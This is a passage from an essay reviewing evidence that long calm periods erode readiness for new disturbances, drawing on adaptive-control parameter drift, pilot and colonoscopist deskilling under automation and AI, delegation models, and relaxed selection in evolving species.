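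In España and Praly's example, the controller needs a parameter error of $d/r$ to hold the output exactly at a target $r$ despite a constant disturbance $d$. With a target of 1 and a disturbance of 0.1, the required error is 0.1, and the system still recovers quickly. If the target drops to 0.05 and the disturbance stays the same, the required error rises to 2, which makes the system unstable.

This is a serious problem for a regulator meant to hold something near zero. The target and the disturbance are then both small, which España and Praly describe as the natural working condition of an adaptive regulator. A slight change in either can switch the system from one kind of behaviour to another.

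A smaller disturbance doesn't necessarily cause a smaller burst. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) describes a worst case in which an output equals an input multiplied by an unknown parameter, plus a disturbance. If the true parameter is 1 and the input is 0.01, a disturbance of 0.03 makes the output 0.04, which is exactly what a parameter of 4 would produce without a disturbance. The algorithm therefore learns the value 4, and when the input later rises to 1, its prediction is wrong by 3. Reducing the initial input to 0.001 and the disturbance to 0.003 leads to the same error. The disturbance must have the same effect as a wrong parameter, so this example shows a limit on what an algorithm can guarantee but doesn't show how often bursts occur.

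Tsakalis also simulated a full controller. For 85 time units, the target made only small movements, and a disturbance pushed the output back towards zero with a force five times its deviation. The controller learned to push the other way with a force about four times the deviation, because the two forces together gave the desired response. Tsakalis then removed the disturbance and raised the target to 1. The controller was now pushing the system away from zero unopposed, and the output burst. With the correct parameters, it would have risen smoothly to the new target. Tsakalis repeated the two phases several times, and the bursts kept recurring.

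This resembles the boat autopilot in the previous section, which learned calm-weather settings. The controller adapted to conditions that included outside help, and lost settings it would need without that help.

### Is too little variety really the cause?

Anderson attributed bursting to a lack of persistent excitation and recommended input signals with a rich mix of frequencies. España and Praly argued that bursting can occur even with persistent excitation. Their system has one unknown parameter, so any nonzero constant target provides persistent excitation. Yet bursts continue when the target is smaller than the disturbance and has the opposite sign. If the two have the same sign, España and Praly expected the bursts to die out gradually and leave a steady oscillation.

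Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, found another way for parameters to drift despite persistent excitation. The adaptive law multiplies the error by the input signal to decide which way to move a parameter. If the system responds more than a quarter of a cycle late at some frequency, that product has the wrong sign on average and the parameter moves the wrong way. Slowing the adaptation down doesn't prevent this. Adaptation stays stable only if the frequencies that move the parameter the right way have a larger total effect than those that move it the wrong way. For example, if a slow signal helps by 0.5 per unit of energy and a fast one harms by 0.2, adaptation is stable as long as the fast signal has less than 2.5 times the energy of the slow one.

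A different objection, made in a review of Anderson's paper, is that the bursts don't occur with the algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich. If so, bursting depends on the algorithm as well as the data. Tsakalis later gave a reason to doubt that any algorithm escapes the problem completely. His worst case applies to every method that finds the true parameters from clean, varied data and adjusts at a limited speed. An algorithm can avoid it only by giving up one of these properties, for example by tolerating small errors forever.

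These accounts are compatible if drift occurs when the information the controller receives is weak compared with the effects its model leaves out. A quiet period, a large disturbance or the wrong kind of input can each cause this. More exposure to disturbances therefore doesn't always protect a system. Shaking the system at frequencies that its model gets wrong could cause the drift that the shaking was meant to prevent.

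### A beam that shook again

Most of this evidence comes from equations and simulations. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) reports parameter drift in an experiment on an aluminium beam half a metre long and a millimetre thick. A bench vise held one end of the beam, and a shaker near the vise vibrated it 20 times a second. The controller drove another shaker near the middle to counteract the vibration, and a laser measured the movement of the free tip. The controller calculated each input from its last 15 inputs and the last 15 measurements, which gave it 30 parameters to adjust.

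The adaptive controller soon cancelled most of the physical beam's vibration, but as it kept adapting, its parameters drifted and control got worse. In a second run, the software froze the parameters once the average vibration fell below 0.05 millimetres, and the vibration stayed low. A simulation gave the same result, but it is weak evidence about how common drift is, because Paredes Salazar and Goel gave the simulated beam light damping and noisy measurements to provoke drift. The experiment on the physical beam is better evidence that drift happens in practice, although they show only one pair of runs.

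The comparison isolates the effect of continued adaptation but not the effect of quiet, since the vibration became small in both runs. Isolating the effect of quiet would have required another run in which varied shaking kept giving the controller information while it adapted.

The experiment also didn't include a new disturbance, such as a tap or a change of frequency, so nobody measured how well either controller would have recovered from one. The same vibration, 20 times a second, continued throughout, and the beam lost some of its resistance to it.

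Adaptation would restart if the vibration rose above the threshold again, so a frozen controller could still respond to a new disturbance. But how quickly it learned would depend on how much weight it still gave to new data.

### Estimators that stop responding

The beam's controller updates its parameters by recursive least squares. This method finds the values that best fit all the data so far and revises them with each new measurement. In the simplest case, where it estimates one constant from noisy measurements, the result is the average of those measurements.

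An average responds less to each new sample as samples accumulate. If the true value jumps after 1,000 samples, the next 100 are only 9% of the total, so the estimate has moved only 9% of the way to the new value. It takes 1,000 samples after the jump to get halfway. Engineers call such an estimator overconfident because its measure of uncertainty, the covariance, has become very small while its actual error is large.

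The covariance, and with it the sensitivity to new data, depends on how much informative data has arrived, not on how calm the period was. If the true value had jumped ten times during the first 1,000 samples, the next sample would have had exactly the same weight. A period without any informative input doesn't reduce the sensitivity, because the covariance then stays constant, as *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) notes.

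The usual remedy is a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of every old sample at each step. With a factor of 0.98, the estimate makes $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, of the jump within 100 samples. But it is also noisier, with a typical random error of about 10% of the error in a single measurement, compared with about 3% for an average of 1,000 measurements.

Forgetting also makes quiet periods dangerous. When the input contains no information, old data continue to fade and nothing replaces them, so the covariance grows by a factor of 1/0.98 at each step and is about 24,000 times as large after 500 steps. If the input then returns at its normal strength, the first new sample gets a weight of 99.8% instead of 2%, and nearly all of its noise enters the estimate.

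A weak first signal is worse than one of normal strength. When the input is at a tenth of its normal strength, a measurement error of 1 would normally shift the estimated parameter by 0.002, but after the quiet period the same error shifts it by more than 8. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls the growth "covariance windup", and engineers were calling its consequences "blow-up" by the 1980s, as the title of *A solution to the blow-up problem in adaptive controllers* shows.

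In this case, a lack of excitation does damage the estimator. It makes the system react too strongly to new evidence, which is the opposite of what the claim about collapse predicts.

The fading can be more selective. *SIFt-RLS* discards old information about a combination of parameters only when new information about it is arriving. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes between the combinations that can be learned from the data and those that can't. For the controller with its output at 1, this would mean updating its estimate of the difference between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ while keeping its estimate of their sum.

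Kalman filters, which navigation systems use to combine predictions with measurements, can come to give new measurements too little weight in the same way. Their designers specify how much the tracked quantity might drift between measurements. If they set this to zero because they expect the quantity to stay constant, the filter ends up computing a plain average. If the quantity then jumps after 1,000 samples, the filter's estimate also moves only 9% of the way to the new value over the next 100.

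Assuming that the estimated quantity wanders a little keeps the filter responsive. Suppose the measurement noise has a variance of 1, and the designer assumes that the quantity wanders with a variance of 0.0004 per step. The weight of each new measurement then settles at about 2%, as it did with a forgetting factor of 0.98. But during a gap in the data, this method adds a fixed amount to the filter's uncertainty at each step, while forgetting multiplies it. After 500 steps without a measurement, the next one gets a weight of about 18%, compared with 99.8% under forgetting.

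Overconfident filters have been a practical concern in spaceflight. When a filter starts with a large error and receives very precise measurements, its calculated uncertainty can shrink faster than its real error, and it begins to ignore measurements that disagree with its estimate. Engineers preparing for Space Shuttle flights deliberately gave such measurements less weight at first, so that the filter would still respond to later ones. NASA (2020) advises designers to include a way to reset the covariance, which represents the filter's calculated uncertainty, without changing the current estimate. It also recommends keeping a backup prediction of the spacecraft's path that no measurement has altered, so that operators can restart the filter from it.

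### What the remedies cost

Controllers can avoid drift by ignoring small errors, a method called a dead zone, but it is hard to choose how large an error to ignore. In España and Praly's example, the dead zone must be at least as wide as the target and the disturbance added together to guarantee that the parameter never leaves the stable range. With a target of 0.05 and a disturbance of 0.1, the controller would have to ignore errors of up to 0.15, three times the target.

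Tsakalis found a similar drawback. With a disturbance of at most 0.5 and a dead zone of 0.6, the bursts shrank considerably, but the error reached nearly 2 when the target was 1. A dead zone can also fail if the system's true parameters change slowly during a quiet period, because the changes then produce no error for the controller to detect.

Leakage pulls the parameters towards a default value so that they can't drift far. The harm this does depends on the default. In the worked example, suppose the controller starts with the ideal pair, 0.9 and 1, and leakage moves both parameters 1% of the way towards zero at each step. The controller uses the error to correct the part of this movement that pushes the output off target, but it can't correct movement along the line of pairs that work. After 100 quiet steps, $g$ has risen from 0 to about 0.6, and after 300 it is about 0.9. It ends up near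 0.95, so a knock takes about as long to fade as it did at $\theta_1 = 1.85$.

Leakage is a loss through disuse that the designer has built in, because the correct values decay unless varied data keep restoring them. The decay is harmless if the controller falls back on a good default. *Physics-based Online Adaptive Koopman Model Predictive Attitude Control for Combined Spacecraft* (2026) describes a controller whose adjustments fade back towards a standard model of the spacecraft as it becomes steady, which works while that model is a good one. Leakage also can't be relied on to prevent bursts. Cao and colleagues cite work showing that bursts can occur with or without it, and España and Praly report a case in which adding leakage made a previously stable controller burst.

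Projection keeps each parameter within a fixed range. Keeping $\theta_1$ between 0.4 and 1.4 would ensure that the effect of every knock shrinks by at least half at each step, but the designer has to know roughly what $a$ and $b$ are to choose that range. A wider range requires less knowledge but allows a larger burst.

Tsakalis tried to avoid this problem by using the data to narrow the range of parameter values. His method rules out any values that would require a disturbance larger than an assumed maximum. In his simulation, this limited the bursts and still let the error fall to zero when there was no disturbance. If the real disturbance exceeds the assumed maximum, however, the data become inconsistent and the algorithm has to restart.

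The order of the phases also mattered in that simulation. When the quiet phase came first, the controller soon had a large burst, which ruled out many bad parameter values. When the order was reversed, there was no large burst, and the later errors were smaller but more persistent. The controller learned less from these errors than from the burst, and the range of values that had not been ruled out by the end was much wider.

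Another option is to add a small probing signal to the input. This supplies the missing information directly, but the output can't settle completely while the signal is on. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) proposes a signal that fades as the parameter estimates improve. It has to fade slowly, because if it disappears before the estimates have converged, they can't converge afterwards. Such a signal suits a system whose parameters stay constant. If they change after the signal has gone, the controller may again have too little information to learn the new values.

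Freezing the parameters avoids both the probing and the drift, and for the beam it needed only a running average of the vibration. But it preserves whatever values the parameters have at that moment. If the controller in the worked example froze at $\theta_1 = 1.85$, it would keep its 45-step recovery indefinitely. The averaging also delays the response to a new disturbance. The average covered about a twentieth of a second (one cycle of the vibration) on the physical beam and two and a half seconds in the simulation.

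España and Praly suggested in 1993 that controllers should stop adapting when they detect drift. They judged freezing adaptation and using dead zones less likely than leakage to make matters worse, although neither removes every unwanted oscillation.

### How well the cases fit the chain

The four links separate cases that look alike from the outside.

| Case | Less exposure? | Capacity or sensitivity fell? | Did disuse cause it? | Worse against something new? |
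|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursting in the equations | Yes, relative to the disturbance | Yes | In part | Yes, for a knock that good settings would cancel |
| Tsakalis's simulation | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| The vibrating beam | Yes, once the vibration was small | Resistance fell | Not tested | Not tested |
| Least squares without forgetting | Not required | Yes, sensitivity | No | Yes, it responds too slowly |
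| Least squares with forgetting | Yes | Yes, it became oversensitive | Yes | Yes, it reacts too strongly |

Tsakalis's simulation comes closest to a full example. It includes a quiet period, a loss of good parameters, a changed situation and an obvious comparison with a controller that kept the right settings. But the quiet period alone would not have caused the loss. The controller also had to keep learning, and a disturbance had to push its parameters away from good values. Freezing the parameters would have preserved them however long the quiet lasted. They therefore had to be protected from bad data, and practice is only one way to do that.

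An experiment on the beam could supply the missing evidence. Three controllers would start with the same good parameters. One would keep adapting with only the small remaining vibration, another would keep adapting under varied extra shaking, and the third would keep its parameters fixed. The experimenters would then expose all three to a new frequency and measure how long each took to reduce the vibration. If the first controller took the longest, comparing it with the second would show that varied shaking had preserved the ability to recover, and comparing it with the third would show that continued adaptation without that shaking had eroded it.

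## Do people who supervise automation lose the ability to take over?

No one can protect a person's skills by freezing them, as Paredes Salazar and Goel could with their beam controller's good settings. An operator who watches a machine do the work keeps learning and forgetting for years, and may then have to take over within seconds.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the usual way of automating a plant weakens operators' ability to take over. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations that nobody could specify in advance. But the routine work that the machine takes over was also the operator's practice for those situations.

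An experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge held that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially control over the size and timing of adjustments, so an expert who has only been monitoring may take over like a beginner. If the process then starts to oscillate, the operator can't easily tell whether the original fault or their own corrections caused it. The fault probably also calls for unusual actions, so an operator whose skills have declined needs more skill than usual.

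Supervisors who rarely control a plant can also end up knowing less about it, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have learned those skills.

Operators can struggle to take over even when they have kept their skills. People can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. They also need time to work out what state the process is in, and some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. Ashby's point about regulators applies here too, because a good automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

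Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. This is an early form of the claim that success can cause collapse, but the paper presents an argument and doesn't measure operators' skills before and after automation.

### Pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew some phases of flight with the automation on and others with some or all of it off.

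The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. Flying the arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% with the autopilot on. The difference was not statistically significant. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying without these aids.

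The pilots had more trouble with speed when they abandoned a landing and climbed away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while flying by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only two of 32 with the flight director off. A loss of manual flying skill alone can't easily explain why they did worse with more help.

The pilots did worse on the tasks that required thinking. Casner and colleagues asked them to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft along its route. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune the equipment correctly, but seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

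The experimenters also secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three failures. In one, they blocked the pressure sensors so that every airspeed display was wrong, much as on flight 447. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 diagnosed the problem. But 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five increased thrust.

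We can't tell whether these pilots had lost their thinking skills, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers and no comparison group had flown without automation. Three of the 16 didn't report much early training with puzzling instrument readings, so some of the weakness may have been there from the start.

Casner and colleagues describe an older study that did measure skills before and after a period of disuse. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand skills had barely faded, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. This is better evidence that disuse erodes a skill, but those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas the 747 pilots had flown about 620 hours in the past year and could have kept in practice by checking the computer's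 work as it went along.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

One measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. After installation, the system was on or off depending on the date. The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

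In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before installation to 22.4% in the three months after, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI and deskilling, mentions the random assignment when it describes this result, but the drop comes from comparing the two periods, and only the choice between AI and no AI after installation was random.

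Much else changed between those periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be chance highs returning to normal.

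Even with AI, the detection rate after installation was 25.3%, lower than before installation. A heavier workload or different patients would lower detection with or without AI, so the drop fits those explanations at least as well as it fits lost skill.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't fall significantly, as it should have if skill had declined. This objection is weaker than it looks because the counts were small. Doctors found about 50 advanced adenomas before installation and 40 after, in line with the smaller number of examinations, but the margin of error allows for a drop of nearly half in the rate per examination.

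The bigger problem for a disuse explanation is that the doctors lost little practice. They did 648 of these examinations without AI after installation, compared with 795 before, a fall of less than a fifth. The later figure also leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation. It would be surprising if such a small change undid skills the doctors had built over an average of 27 years.

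A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to perform well without AI, and weaker doctors showed no significant change. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group cautioned that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, patients and methods to settle the matter. Their doctors also kept working without AI part of the time, so neither this study nor the shorter one shows what would happen if unaided practice stopped.

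### Short experiments with AI assistance

Randomised experiments can rule out changes in patients or workload, but so far they have been short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems and gave some of them a chatbot that already had the answers. They then took the chatbot away without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

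Part of that gap came from how the experiment screened participants. It dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and because the chatbot helped weak participants pass, this removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a screening test before anyone had AI, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant.

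Most people in the second AI group said they used the chatbot mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may reflect differences that already existed between them.

Adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference between the groups. The AI group may have had less practice, since the control group had just worked on 11 problems without help, or it may have lost the will to try. In the first experiment, the AI group also skipped more problems, although skipping brought no reward.

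In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured people's performance before and after help was available and compared it with a control group's. The 124 participants used a set of clues to put six objects in order. In the middle phase, some could give up a few points to learn one object's position. Everyone worked alone again at the end.

All groups got faster. People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive AI help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The difference between cheap help and no help was only weak evidence of an effect, and final accuracy was about the same in every group. If AI did any harm here, it slowed people's learning of a new skill rather than eroding a skill they already had.

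*Brainrot* summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those who had AI assistance ended up understanding the code less well and debugging less skilfully than those without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that results like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill. It also reviews an experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected no later decline in skill.

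### Lost skill, lost attention or misplaced trust

A supervisor may fail to take over because they no longer know how, because they stopped watching, or because they saw the warning signs and trusted the machine anyway.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings (correlations of 0.56 and 0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose their thinking skills. Easily distracted pilots may also have flown worse during the study even though their skills were intact.

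The colonoscopy result could also reflect a change in effort more than in ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They also cite an experiment in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, separate two other possibilities. A doctor might accept a wrong suggestion from the AI, or might gradually pay less attention to the part of the job that the AI does and more to other parts, such as checking blind spots. The second change could be harmless while the AI is working. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating.

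Misplaced trust can still fit the claim that success leads to collapse, because it makes people less sensitive to signs of trouble. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest that this trust could grow because each satisfactory use makes people rely on a system a little more, while serious failures are too rare to correct that reliance. They offer this as a perspective and don't measure it. Lost attention fits the claim less well, because if it sets in within half an hour, it doesn't require a long period without trouble.

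The remedies should differ too. A distracted pilot should perform well again as soon as they are told a failure is coming, and one who trusts the automation too much should become more careful after seeing its errors. A pilot who has lost the skill would need practice.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a test for lost skill. An organisation would give an AI checking tool to its teams in random order, so that some had used it longer than others. It would then test all the teams without the tool. It would also assign extra training at random. If the training prevented a decline, lost practice would be the likely cause.

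### Two models of collapse

Since no experiment has followed people through years of delegation, two papers from 2026 use equations to explore where it might lead. *The enrichment paradox* tracks human capability $H$ and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, $D$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

The first term is learning, which depends on the skill people already have and the share of tasks they still do themselves. The small number $\varepsilon$ lets them learn from almost nothing. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. In another equation, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others around them delegate.

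Suppose $\beta$ is a quarter of $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If people delegate 60% of tasks, capability settles at about 0.63. It settles at 0.28 if they delegate 75%, and at 0.10 if they delegate 80%. Once people delegate most of their work, a little extra practice raises their capability a lot.

The paper's best-known numbers come from simulating 100 such people with an AI whose capability is 0.9. Their average capability ends up at 0.127 if the AI never fails, and at 0.346 if it is unavailable in a random 25% of time steps. The gain occurs because $D$ drops to zero during an outage, so people practise and stop forgetting. If $\beta$ were zero, capability would never fall in the model. The simulated outages do no damage, though they might in a hospital, so the result can't show that people would be better off with unreliable AI.

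The data behind the model are not an independent test of it, because Park, Kim and Han, who built it, set its forgetting rates to match four sets of findings, including the Polish colonoscopy result and simulator tests of pilots. They counted the whole fall in adenoma detection as lost capability. For the pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss, assuming that nearly all of them had once been able to do the tasks. In their simulations, human capability collapses when AI capability passes about 0.85, but they call this threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

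Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, $z$. People maintain it through exploration $s$, meaning the diagnosing, experimenting and revising they do themselves:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\, s\, z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho(1-s)z$$

Exploration rebuilds capacity at a rate set by $\eta$, and routine work erodes it at a rate set by $\rho$. The exponent $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so people with little capacity left gain much less from exploring. Battu's reason is that they may also have lost the mentors and routines that help people learn. If $\gamma = 2$, the high-capacity state disappears once exploration falls below

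$$s_c = \frac{4\rho}{\eta + 4\rho}$$

With $\eta = 4$ and $\rho = 1$, this threshold is 0.5. In Battu's example, exploration starts at 0.85, and AI at full intensity reduces it by 0.6. Capacity settles at 0.95 without AI and at 0.71 with AI at half intensity. Once intensity passes 0.58, capacity falls towards zero.

The exponent $\gamma$ produces this cliff. If it were 1 and everything else stayed the same, capacity would decline smoothly and still be 0.25 with AI at full intensity. Battu assumes the higher value rather than estimating it from data. If AI led people to explore more, as a tool that suggests competing explanations might, it would raise capacity instead.

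After a collapse, reducing AI use may not be enough to restore capacity. In the same example, if people stop using AI completely, capacity recovers unless it has fallen below about 0.05. If they only cut AI use to half intensity, capacity must still be above 0.29 to recover.

In Battu's model, people with less capacity are also slower to adapt to new conditions. When conditions change, they have to abandon a routine that used to work, and they do so at a rate roughly proportional to $e^{-c/z}$, where $z$ is capacity and $c$ is larger for harder changes. If $c$ is 2, halving capacity from 0.8 to 0.4 makes them about 12 times slower to abandon the routine. Familiar work could go on as well as ever in the meantime. But the formula is another assumption, and nobody has yet checked it against people who had to change course.

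### Has anyone tested a new emergency?

The measured cases each support only part of the chain.

| Study | Less exposure? | Capacity or sensitivity fell? | Did disuse cause it? | Worse against something new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues, pilots | Yes, by their own account | Likely for thinking skills, but no earlier test | Not tested | Many struggled, but no comparison group |
| Budzyń and colleagues, colonoscopy | Slightly | Detection fell | Not tested | Not tested |
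| Okumura and colleagues, colonoscopy | Partly | No decline found | No decline to explain | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Yes, for minutes | Lower than the control group | Less practice or less effort | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, puzzles | Yes, for minutes | No, skill grew more slowly | No loss to explain | Not tested |

The 1971 pilot study supports the first three links better than any of these, but the people it studied had stopped work completely rather than supervised a machine.

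Only Casner and colleagues gave people an emergency they weren't expecting. It was more a surprise than a new kind of problem, since blocked airspeed sensors were a well-known danger by then. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, and they handled the three failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, a real benefit could have gone unnoticed. But if the training didn't help, pilots who had kept up every drill might have set off the stall warning just as often.

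## Do species lose defences and flexibility when conditions stay constant?

A pilot's skill fades within one career, while the responses that animals, plants and microbes inherit can fade over generations. These inherited responses are in one respect easier to study than pilots' skills, because a biologist can split a population and remove a disturbance from one half for dozens of generations while keeping it for the other.

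Removing a disturbance is one way to relax selection on a trait. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of eyesight in dark caves and defences against predators where there are none. Other sources of selection still act on the trait, so it may persist, shrink or take on a new function.

Many inherited responses depend on phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to develop or behave differently in different environments. (In machine learning, network plasticity is a neural network's ability to keep learning.) The African savannah butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, for example, has prominent eyespots in the wet season and dull, camouflaged wings in the dry season. The main cue is the temperature during its development.

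Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, use a standard equation for such a response:

$$P = a + bC$$

Here $P$ is the trait value that the organism develops and $C$ is the cue. The organism inherits a baseline, $a$, and the strength of its response to the cue, $b$. Suppose the best trait value always equals the cue. When the cue is 2, an organism with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ develops the best value, and so does one with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. If the cue then rises to 5, the first organism develops a value of 5, while the second still develops a value of 2.

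The same problem arose with the adaptive controllers that held their target equally well with good and bad settings. While the cue stays at 2, natural selection can't favour the flexible organism. What happens to the flexibility then depends on whether it reduces survival or reproduction.

### Cost and decay

If a response has drawbacks, individuals with a weaker version of it leave more offspring once the species no longer needs it. Lahti and colleagues describe *Culex* mosquitoes that resist insecticide because it can't disable their altered version of an enzyme. But the altered enzyme works less well in the mosquito's nervous system. Without insecticide, resistant mosquitoes tend to be smaller than others, less likely to survive the winter and more likely to be eaten by predators.

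A response can decay through mutation even if keeping it does no harm. Copying errors damage the genes behind every trait, and natural selection normally removes the damaged versions because their carriers leave fewer offspring. If the trait isn't needed, those carriers leave as many offspring as the rest of the population, and the damage builds up.

Masel, King and Maughan (2007), in *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, calculated how long this takes. In their model, mutations destroy phenotypic plasticity at a rate $m$ per generation, and individuals without it have a reproductive advantage $s$. In a constant environment, the expected time until a population loses it depends mainly on

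$$\frac{1}{m + s/2}$$

Population size makes little difference to how long a population takes to lose phenotypic plasticity, because that time grows only with the logarithm of population size. If $m$, the rate at which mutations destroy plasticity, is one in a million per generation, the main term in that time is a million generations when plasticity does not reduce reproduction, but about 2,000 when it reduces reproduction by 0.1%.

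The few field measurements of trait decay without selection also suggest that it is slow. Lahti and colleagues cite a study of aspen, a tree that can spread without seeds, in which the fitness of sexual reproduction fell by 0.01% to 0.1% a year. At those rates, fitness would take roughly 700 to 7,000 years to halve. Most studies that looked for selection against an unused trait found it, but they mostly examined traits such as armour or resistance rather than the ability to switch between forms. Experiments usually find that this ability reduces fitness only slightly, according to Oostra, Brakefield and colleagues (2014) in *On the fate of seasonally plastic traits in a rainforest butterfly*.

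Even genes that are switched off can have a cost. When food runs out, the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can become a spore, a dormant form that withstands heat and radiation. A cell that always has food never makes one, but it still has to copy the spore genes each time it divides. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, asked whether this tiny expense is enough for selection to remove the genes. They compared how fast two kinds of mutation spread through a population: deletions, which save the cost of copying, and substitutions of single letters, which save nothing. The ratio is

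$$\frac{2N_e s}{1 - e^{-2N_e s}} \times \frac{U_{\text{del}}}{U_{\text{sub}}}$$

where $N_e$ is the effective population size, $s$ is the advantage of the deletion, and each $U$ is the rate at which that kind of mutation arises. Substitutions arise 2.8 times as often, so deletions spread faster only if $2N_e s$ is above about 2.6. In a population of 100 million, an advantage of one part in 77 million would be enough. Karakoç and colleagues estimate that deleting a stretch about as long as a typical gene saves enough energy to pass the threshold.

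Laboratory bacteria have lost the ability to form spores much faster than one prediction, which was that mutation alone would take about 100 million generations to destroy it. Even at one generation per hour, that would take over 11,000 years. *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* (2007) found that mutation alone could explain the loss in four of five experimental populations, though with some evidence that selection helped.

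Selection can act quickly against a response when using it puts an organism at a disadvantage. *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis* (Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues, 2025) describes bacteria that were moved to fresh food 11 times and were making fewer spores by the fourth move. A spore takes eight to ten hours to form, while a growing cell can divide in an hour or less, so a cell that starts forming a spore shortly before food arrives falls far behind cells that don't. But the loss isn't inevitable, since *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* describes another line of the same species that lived in rich medium and could still form spores.

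### Beetles, algae and smelt

The most careful of the animal experiments removed parental care. Burying beetles raise their young on the carcass of a small animal, and both parents feed the larvae, although the larvae can survive alone in the laboratory. Bladon, Pascoal and colleagues (2023), in *The evolutionary demise of a social interaction*, kept four populations of these beetles. Generation after generation, they removed the parents before the eggs hatched in two populations and let them stay in the other two.

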